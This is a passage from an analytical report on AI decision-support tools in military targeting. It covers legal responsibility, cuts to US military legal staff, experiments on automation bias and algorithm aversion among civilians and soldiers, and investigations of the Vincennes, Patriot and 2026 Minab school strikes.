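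Developers face even less legal risk, at least in US courts. After a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court threw out the case in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because the claims arose from combat. Outside combat, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects a contractor that built equipment to the government's specifications, but only if the contractor warned the government about any dangers it knew of that the government did not.

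That condition would also be a good rule for targeting software. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, insists that the person held responsible will be a commander, "not a machine or a software engineer". She has a point, since a commander who could blame the supplier might check targets less carefully. Shoker and Dorsey reply, in effect, that companies shape these systems and hold information that states need to assess them. The two positions are compatible if suppliers must disclose error rates and commanders must act on them.

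### US military lawyers since 2025

A safeguard that depends on a lawyer's doubts works only if there are enough lawyers and they feel free to object. Both conditions have changed in the United States. The Trump administration has pushed out senior officers, including three top military lawyers, according to Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said lawyers he fired would have been "roadblocks to orders", according to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*.

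In March 2026, during the Iran war, he ordered a review of the services' legal offices. Natoaktual.cz reports that the review covers operational law and the possible transfer of some uniformed lawyers' roles to civilians. In May he set up a panel to examine the whole military legal system, after disbanding an independent panel the year before.

Hegseth's stated reason is that bloated legal offices had pulled lawyers away from advising commanders in the field. If the review moved lawyers from contract work to operations centres, target files could get more scrutiny. Critics doubt that this is the purpose. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, told Military Times that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers got in the way of rapid battlefield decisions (*Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published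 the results of either review.

The administration has lent military lawyers to civilian agencies. According to Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, roughly 600 served as immigration judges and special assistant US attorneys. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs in civilian roles*, writes of dozens. The Pentagon authorised up to 600 transfers in 2025, so the larger figure may include some that were approved but had not been made. If all 600 came from active duty, they would be about one in eight of the corps. Neither figure shows how many of them had been reviewing targets.

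Nobody has measured whether the dismissals have made lawyers more reluctant to object. They probably have, and a ready-made draft concluding that a strike is lawful would make it easier to stay silent. The same software could also help a nervous lawyer, because telling a general that the system has flagged a clinic is safer than raising the doubt alone.

Some of the change in legal review would have happened without machine-prepared targets. Modirzadeh (2025), who spoke to current and former legal advisers from the United States and allied forces, describes a widespread worry that legal expectations do not fit a large war against an enemy such as China. The advisers want to keep the law but apply it in ways they consider feasible in such a war. If that means less review of each target, armies may come to see machine-drafted assessments as necessary.

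Lawyers also depend on colleagues who assess civilian harm, for example to learn whether earlier casualty estimates were too low. *Politico* reported that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties went from ten people to one.

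## Experiments on whether users follow the system

Reviewing a target protects civilians only if the reviewer will overrule the software when it is wrong and accept its correction when it is right. Much of the legal writing on targeting assumes that reviewers will defer to the software. Shereshevsky complains that scholars have repeated this assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although few have tested it. Researchers have now run a handful of experiments with military tasks, with mixed results.

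### Members of the public as aircraft spotters and drone operators

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), tested about 1,000 civilian adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

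Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, an adviser usually gave a recommendation, and they could keep or change their answer. The screen described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

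Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with participants' knowledge and experience of AI. Holding other factors constant, it was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and well-informed people rely on it about as much as they should.

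The curve fits that account, but about half the advice was right, so changing an answer could correct an error as easily as cause one. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly during practice and whom AI advice then led to change between a right and a wrong answer. About 50 per cent of these changes were for the better among those with little background in AI, and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This supports the idea that knowing about AI helps people judge when to listen to it, and it is better evidence than the curve.

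Participants' practice scores averaged 2.65 out of 5, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively trained. Some of the apparent excessive trust in AI may therefore have been a reasonable response to a task that most participants could barely do.

People who generally trusted AI more than the median participant changed their answers more often when the algorithm was described as well tested, while people below the median paid little attention to the description. If operators are similar, an on-screen note about how thoroughly the software has been tested will mostly influence those who already trust AI.

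Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference in two experiments where more than 500 people played drone operators. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. The participants then saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

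The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong. Even so, when it disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer in nearly 60 per cent of cases in the first experiment and about two-thirds in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and participants trusted a more human-looking robot only slightly more.

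That result is worrying, but participants had seen each image for less than a second and could check the robot's assessment only against a fading memory. The experiment is therefore less relevant to an analyst looking at a labelled image than to a commander who hears a summary of a video she has not seen, or to a drone crew that has lost sight of a van and must rely on the software's record of where it went.

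### West Point cadets and the same aircraft

People with military training may behave differently. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with future army officers, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

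To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer by checking the picture against the guide. They counted how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one because the AI recommended it. Cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians of the same age in 9.0 per cent.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 per cent) or a human analyst (6.1 per cent) made little difference to them. The matched public sample responded very little to either difference.

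Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated, since a well-tested adviser usually deserves more trust. But in this experiment the description was uninformative, because both kinds of adviser were right at random. The cadets believed the on-screen claims about testing and could not check them. That is reasonable if armed forces display only true claims of this kind. If a supplier's claim of "extensive testing" refers to tests in a desert and the army is fighting in a jungle, officers who heed the description could be misled more than those who ignore it.

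Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching on AI and military decisions may explain the difference between cadets and civilians, but say they cannot prove this. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias could work. The cadets did know more about AI than the public. They were both more enthusiastic about it and more worried about its dangers, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public tended to agree.

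However, the study's statistical model gives this explanation little support. Kahn and colleagues estimated the chance of following wrong advice from several characteristics at once, including background in AI, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. Only being a West Point cadet predicted the error. Something about the cadets mattered, but it does not seem to have been their knowledge of AI, at least as the survey measured it.

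Factors other than training could also explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets took the survey in 2025, after chatbots and their mistakes had become well known, while the public took it in 2022. Officers in training may also take more care over a military task sent by their own course director. The cadets were better at the task, with an average practice score of 77 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the matched civilians. A fair test of training would randomly assign some cadets to a course on automation bias and compare them with cadets who had not taken it.

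### The trials behind the percentages

The headline rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower than the rates at which people gave in to wrong advice, because the trials counted seem to include ones in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the reported totals seem too large for that. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four in nine rounds should have had an AI adviser, which makes about 524 trials. The reported total is 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the reported total is 1,592. If Kahn and colleagues had kept only contradictions, the totals should have been about half as large.

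The rates across all trials understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it, because they include trials in which the advice was right. The statistical model uses only trials with wrong advice, and estimates the chance of following it at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Both figures are twice as high as the rates across all trials, but the ratio between the groups is about the same. The estimate for cadets is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, because it depends on only 20 mistakes.

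A larger problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion seem to include trials in which the participant already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. They define rejection as not changing one's answer, but a cadet who had correctly called an aircraft friendly had no reason to change that answer when the AI agreed.

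A rough reconstruction for the cadets shows how much this could matter, assuming that the AI was right in half of the 516 trials and that their first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice.

| | AI was right (258 trials) | AI was wrong (258 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 199 trials, with nothing to correct | 199 trials, in 20 of which the cadet changed to the wrong answer |
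| First answer wrong | 59 trials, in 29 of which the cadet accepted the correction and in 30 refused it | 59 trials, in which the AI confirmed the mistake |

On these assumptions, the cadet was already right in 199 of the 229 cases of "aversion" and refused a useful correction in the other 30. The cadets would have refused about half of the corrections they needed and followed about 10 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer.

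The test rounds were harder than the practice, so fewer first answers may have been right. If 65 per cent of first answers in each group were right, the cadets would have refused about two-thirds of the useful corrections and the public slightly more than 70 per cent. Refusing good advice therefore still looks more common than following bad advice in both groups, but the reported 44 and 45 per cent are not enough to establish whether cadets refuse good advice less often than civilians do.

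"Algorithm aversion" is also a doubtful name for these refusals. The cadets changed their answers about as rarely for a human analyst as for an AI, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds at all. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Teaching officers to trust AI more would address the wrong problem if they were equally unwilling to take advice from colleagues.

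The paper also reports two different levels of switching without explaining why. In its summary tables, cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of rounds with advice and the public in 23 per cent, but its discussion gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The higher figures may include people who moved away from advice that had agreed with them, perhaps because they were guessing or clicked carelessly. If so, about half of all the changes did not involve following the adviser. That would also weaken the evidence for the curve in the earlier nine-country study, which counted every change of answer. The comparisons between groups and between kinds of adviser are more reliable than any single percentage.

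### A replica of a targeting screen

The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, came much closer to the decision a commander makes than identifying an aircraft does. Aircraft identification resembles one small part of targeting and involves no civilians, casualty estimate or decision to attack.

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in real targeting. They then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, rather than widespread automation bias. Features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion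 and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

This appears to be the study that Shereshevsky describes conducting with the political scientists Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In his account, participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers provided the intelligence than when a decision-support system did. The gap was largest when many civilians were likely to be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

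In the University of Haifa project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers ask whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human intelligence because of AI's limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for it. The researchers therefore do not seem to have set out to vindicate the software.

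Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account gives the size of the gap. With more than 2,000 participants, even a small difference could be statistically reliable. "Aversion" could describe a fall in approvals from 62 to 58 per cent or from 80 to 40 per cent, but the two would have very different implications for an army.

A commenter on the Schneier post, who cited the paper's figures, wrote that participants in the second experiment received three pieces of source data for each strike. The commenter also wrote that participants who were male, politically conservative or vengeful towards the adversary tended to approve more strikes. A blog comment is weak evidence for these details, but if they are right, some of the variation in approvals came from differences between participants and would remain whatever the interface looked like.

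### Why caution about AI could grow with the expected harm

The larger gap at high expected harm seems to suggest that people are specifically averse to letting a machine influence a decision that will kill civilians. A simpler possible explanation is that they just trust the software slightly less than they would trust an analyst.

Suppose the commander in the tyre-workshop case would accept up to ten civilian deaths to destroy the rockets if she were certain they were there. The strike is worth less to her if she is less sure. When an analyst reports the rockets, she is 90 per cent sure and might accept nine deaths. When the report comes from the software, she is 70 per cent sure and might accept seven.

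The commander approves a strike that would probably kill two civilians whether the evidence comes from the analyst or the software. If the strike would probably kill eight, she approves it only when the evidence comes from the analyst. She trusts the software equally in both strikes, but that trust affects her decision only when the expected harm is high enough to make the decision close. The law does not prescribe this arithmetic, and a commander would not do it explicitly. But a proportionality judgement has to account for how likely the attack is to achieve anything, so a commander relying on weaker evidence should tolerate less civilian harm.

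If this explanation is correct, the participants may have been doing what the law requires. Their greater caution towards the software was justified if it was less accurate than the analysts, but excessive if it was equally accurate. The published summaries do not state what participants knew about the accuracy of either source.

Accountability could have a similar effect. An officer who approves a disastrous strike on an analyst's advice can point to a colleague who was also persuaded. An officer who approves it on a software recommendation may expect harder questions, especially if many civilians died. Neither explanation requires officers to dislike machines. An experiment could separate the two by telling some participants how accurate each source is and telling others that a board will review their decision.

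### Aversion and over-reliance at the same time

Shereshevsky writes that the experiment found no evidence of automation bias. This is true if automation bias means trusting AI more than people. But the usual definition compares a person's reliance with the system's accuracy, and the result doesn't show whether participants were biased in that sense.

Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, and the intelligence behind 40 of them is wrong. They approve 80 when the intelligence comes from analysts and 70 when it comes from AI, so they are slightly averse to the AI compared with analysts. But they trust both sources too much, because only 60 of the strikes rest on sound intelligence. Even if every refusal was correct, relying on the AI led them to approve at least ten strikes on wrong targets.

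An experiment can show that people over-rely on AI only if it includes cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, as the aircraft experiments did. A study that compares approval rates can show which source people prefer. That result is useful because many critics had predicted the opposite preference.

The same problem affects the finding on source data. The gap between human and AI intelligence closed, possibly because participants looked at the evidence, recognised that it was sound and approved strikes they would otherwise have refused. But the extra detail may instead have made the AI seem more credible without helping anyone to judge it. In the example of the 100 strikes, approvals of AI-proposed strikes would rise from 70 to 80 in either case, but the ten additional strikes might all be on real rocket stores in the first case and on ordinary workshops in the second.

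Source data matter legally because they let the reviewer verify the target and, sometimes, refuse the strike. The best test would therefore include strikes in which the data contradict the recommendation. For example, the system might label a target a "rocket store" when its three sources are two copies of the same phone call and a photograph of tyres. If showing the source data lowered approvals in such cases and raised them where the data were good, it would have improved judgement. If it raised approvals in both, the feature would be dangerous however much users liked it. Civilian research on explanations has encountered the same difficulty.

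The study is also hard to reconcile with what Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham about approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. It does not refute their accounts, because an officer could be sceptical of AI in a survey and still approve its targets quickly on a superior's orders. The participants were not working through a long list in the weeks after a massacre, under superiors who wanted more targets, and they knew that researchers would look at their answers. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation rather than a bias in the operator.

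### What soldiers count as a trustworthy system

Researchers have also examined which features make soldiers trust AI, or whether its information affects their choices at all. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied US military personnel's trust in AI used for strategic-level deliberations during a crisis, several levels above the choice of a single target. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features the researcher varies at random. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature contributes to the overall judgement.

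Lushenko found that trust depended on a "tightly calibrated" set of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This fits the cadets' response to the description of testing, since both groups of military participants distinguished between AI systems by what they were told about them, instead of trusting or distrusting AI in general. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which military participants trusted AI in theory but had conservative views on how it should be used and supervised.

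Stated trust is weaker evidence than behaviour. A person may sincerely say that they would trust only a closely supervised system, yet accept whatever is on the screen during a night shift. Lushenko's participants also judged descriptions of systems. An officer on a targeting staff rarely gets to choose between systems, and may never learn most of the facts that a conjoint experiment provides.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues for the Australian Army's research centre, starts with a possible benefit of these systems. A tool could scan a camera feed and quickly alert a soldier to weapons, camouflage or military vehicles. With better information, the soldier might make a better decision about whether to shoot.

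After a pilot study, the team ran a more controlled choice experiment in which participants chose what to do in simulated situations and answered open-ended questions immediately afterwards. The results suggest that people deciding whether to use lethal force may not always give weight to information from AI. If so, improving the software's accuracy would not be enough to improve soldiers' choices, because a soldier who has already decided to shoot on other grounds may disregard correct information that a person is unarmed.

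### Why the results differ

The four main experiments measured different things.

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | What counted as following it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Yes, in the easier rounds | Changing an answer after advice | 23% changed overall; with AI advice, most often at a moderate level of AI background |
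| Holbrook and colleagues | More than 500 people | No, they had only their memory | Changing an answer when the robot disagreed | Most answers reversed, although the advice was random |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 matched civilians | Yes, in the rounds used to measure bias | Changing a right answer to a wrong one | 8.3% of cadets' trials with wrong advice and 18.2% of civilians' |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Better when they had source data | Approving a strike | More approvals on human intelligence, until source data closed the gap |

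Participants deferred most in Holbrook's experiments, where they could not look at the evidence again. The cadets, who had the aircraft and the guide in front of them, deferred much less. Access to the original evidence may therefore matter more than general attitudes to AI, although the studies also differed in their participants and in how they presented the adviser. The same explanation would apply to drafted text, because a commander who reads only a summary is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants than to that of the cadets.

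High stakes seem a less satisfactory explanation. Shereshevsky notes that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risk is high, which would account for the Israeli result. Yet Holbrook's participants also believed they were simulating life-and-death decisions, and they deferred anyway. The stakes were imaginary in every study, since no one died if a cadet misread a tail fin and the bonus for completing the survey did not depend on correct answers.

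Ignoring the AI's advice also means different things in different tasks. An aircraft spotter who ignores the AI keeps an answer that may be wrong in either direction, mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy or an enemy for a friend. An officer who ignores an AI recommendation to strike usually leaves things as they are, so reluctance to act looks the same as reluctance to trust the AI. If the software had instead recommended cancelling a strike that the staff had already prepared, an officer averse to algorithms would have gone ahead with it. Experiments on approving strikes cannot show whether soldiers would also discount a machine's warning that a building is a clinic, which may be more dangerous for civilians.

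In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants answered before they saw any advice, whereas Maven and similar systems usually show the image with the label already on it. Earlier research on time pressure suggests that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming their own view, so the cadets' low error rate may understate the errors of operators who see only labelled images.

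Time could have an effect in the same direction. The cadets were hurried, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft, but only for ten rounds, and the entire survey took them a median of 12 minutes. A targeting officer's shift lasts hours, and fatigue and boredom may change how carefully she looks.

Finally, participants in the aircraft experiments had no chance to learn how good the adviser was, because they received feedback only in the practice rounds, before any adviser appeared. Operators who use a system every day form an impression of it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An adviser that is right half the time, as in these experiments, may therefore produce fewer of these errors than a good system would. The cadets'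 results are the best evidence so far on how military users respond to wrong advice, but they cover only users who are new to the adviser.

### Omissions, long use and decisions by several people

None of these studies measured errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues explain that their design could not measure them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. An omission test would need an image in which something important is unmarked. For example, participants might review twenty images of a town with every military vehicle boxed, and one image would also show an unmarked ambulance entrance. The researchers would compare how many people notice the entrance with and without the boxes. An interface could cause users to miss the clinic behind the workshop in the same way, but no experiment with soldiers appears to have tested this.

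Nobody has followed military users over weeks to see how their trust in a system changes. Trust might fall as they see the system fail, or rise as they get used to it being right, and both could happen to the same person at different times. The armed forces may already hold relevant data. If a system records each recommendation and each decision, they could check whether operators disagree with it less often in their third month than in their first. They would also have to find out which recommendations were right, because operators might disagree less often if the software had improved.

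All four experiments tested people one at a time, so they cannot show whether people handling the same target file catch each other's mistakes or assume someone else has checked. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments, mainly to find out how orders from above affect reliance on AI. Cadets aged about 22 do not approve strikes, and the researchers would also like to test non-commissioned officers, officers from other services and mid- or late-career personnel.

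Experienced commanders might do better than cadets because they have seen more intelligence turn out to be wrong, or worse because they have less time and trust their staff more.

Participants also had fewer choices than people in a targeting cell. They could keep or change an answer, or approve or refuse a strike. The law often requires something in between, such as another drone pass, a smaller bomb or a delay until morning. A participant who approved a strike with a large bomb counts the same in the results as one who would have insisted on a smaller bomb. *Black Box Warfare* added the targeting screen that the survey by Statman and colleagues lacked, and varied the expected harm. An experiment that also let officers ask for more evidence or change the weapon would show whether an interface affects the precautions they take.

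## What investigated strikes show

The participants in those experiments knew that nobody would die. Investigations of real strikes avoid that weakness, but investigators cannot repeat a strike with a different screen. Even when they find out what the screen showed and what the crew did, they can only infer whether the interface caused a mistake. How reliable that inference is depends on the records.

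Two older cases from air defence are much better documented than any recent strike on the ground. Writers usually cite the first as an example of a crew ignoring correct data and the second as an example of crews trusting wrong data.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had thought the plane was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

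Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's Aegis air-defence system. The tapes showed an aircraft in a civilian air corridor, climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But some men in the control room had reported that it was descending, and one had reported a military code. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which crew members unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected.

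The captain relied on what his men called out, and they seem to have misread the computer's altitude reading rather than distrusted it. The large screens did not display altitude. Operators read it as a number on a small display and had to remember the previous number to know whether the aircraft was climbing. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his identification equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner took off.

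Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the findings but wanted the navy to study whether the large screens could show if an aircraft was ascending or descending. The interface was therefore a plausible contributing cause, even though its data were correct. Nobody can know whether seeing the word "ascending" would have stopped the captain, who had minutes to decide, was already in a gunfight and had received no answer to his radio warnings.

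### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites both as examples of automation bias. According to the paper, operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

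In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the battery. The Patriot crew interrogated it electronically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

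The inquiry found that the software mislabelled the aircraft partly because its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which covered weapons from all over the world, were too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also found that the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have contradicted the label. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

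There is a strong case that the interface was a cause here, since a wrong label led directly to the launch. It is less clear that the crew showed automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term only when operators could have consulted evidence that contradicted the system. They call the bias weak if operators fail to look at such evidence, and strong if they look at it and follow the system anyway. Earlier display faults gave the crew a reason for general caution, but the inquiry did not describe another source available to them that identified this track as a friendly aircraft. Its findings are hard to match with Talbert's account of the Patriot cases, in which crews trusted the software over contrary human observations.

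The loss of the F/A-18 fits the term even less well. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a false missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers readied. The system was set to fire automatically, so readying the launchers was enough to make it fire. On that account, the officers lost track of which mode the system was in, and nobody decided to trust a recommendation. Mode confusion calls for a different display than misplaced trust does.

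In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It criticised an operating philosophy in which the system worked largely automatically and operators learned to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in this campaign the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Because nearly everything in the sky was friendly, even a very small error rate could produce fatal false alarms, as with the classifier in the district of 100,000 people.

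### The school at Minab

Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

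Sources disagree about the number of dead. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had been killed, which Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, could not confirm. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) gives at least 175. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports Iranian claims of 168 to 180, which an Iranian-American journalist doubted, and notes that the US government had confirmed no figure. Bloomberg later reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Some figures may count only students and others everyone killed at the site, but even the lowest makes this one of the deadliest US targeting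 errors in decades.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 a wall separated it from the compound and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website, and online maps labelled it. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

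That database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff fed it into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day. The officials said Maven helped staff prepare target lists in several minutes instead of hours, and that some personnel at Central Command relied on the software too much, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why.

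The civilian-harm team did not review the site either, partly because the Pentagon had cut the team and partly because planners had decided not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials do not know whether one would have caught the error.

### Whether people or AI were at fault

In March 2026, former officers and people familiar with the campaign gave a different account to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the compound had probably been on a US target list for years as a deliberate target, and that human analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake because it can take in far more material.

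The error came from a classification that was already wrong years before the war and that no model had produced. The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence staff chose the wrong building and databases failed to show that the embassy had moved there three years earlier.

Targeting procedures exist to catch errors before a strike, so the origin of an error only partly explains why a strike went wrong. If the officials' account is accurate, staff did less checking because they believed the software was doing it. That would be an error of omission, a kind that no experiment with soldiers has measured. The explanation "humans, not AI" is therefore too simple, because the staff's mistaken belief was about the software.

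In a reply carried by the Los Angeles Times, Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and said no evidence showed its software was at fault. The company may well be right about who had to maintain the database. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract says. An interface can therefore contribute to an accident without malfunctioning, if it appears to check something it does not.

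The evidence for over-reliance is still second-hand. Officials describing an unpublished inquiry may prefer to blame a tool, and its supplier may prefer to blame the data. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that mistakes made under an unreasonable workload, or without time to verify, should not count as automation bias, and they apply this to the reported use of Lavender. At Minab, the order for an overwhelming first day had shortened the time for finalising targets, so some staff may have had no real chance to check them.

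In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this went beyond negligence. The mission, whose findings are not legally binding, also saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

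### What the screen could have shown about the data's age

Nobody has said publicly what Maven displayed for the Minab site, or whether it showed a date. A single date would not have been enough, because a target entry has several, and the one that mattered at Minab was when someone last confirmed the building's use. Suppose an analyst measured the coordinates in January 2026, a satellite took the latest picture in February, and someone last checked what the building was used for in 2012. A screen showing "updated February 2026" would be accurate but badly misleading.

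Showing that date would have let reviewers sort the list by it. If 100 of the 1,000 first-day targets had a use that nobody had confirmed in five years, ten reviewers could have checked them all in five hours, at half an hour per target. The Pentagon had been planning the war, so it would be hard to call such a small check infeasible.

However, an old date is weak evidence of an error. A naval base usually remains a naval base, so most of those 100 sites would still match their descriptions on file, and reviewers who had confirmed ninety in a row might approve the school too. Comparing images would narrow the search. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they notice an anomaly, can ask for software to compare old and new pictures pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A person must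 therefore notice something odd before the software looks for changes, although the software is probably better at detecting them. Running the comparison on every old entry would have picked out the new walls and entrances, and a person could then have asked what they were for.

Maven draws on so many sources that a user may reasonably assume the screen includes whatever colleagues have already found out, but it did not include the 2019 note, the one remark that would have mattered. A list of the databases the software had and had not searched would at least have corrected that assumption.

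After the strike, Palantir added functions that review the underlying intelligence again, look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, and that staff who had expected it before February were relying on a check the software did not yet perform. Palantir has published no figures on how many errors the functions miss.

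### The unpublished investigation

By 5 March, US investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. A preliminary inquiry then described a targeting mistake based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command.

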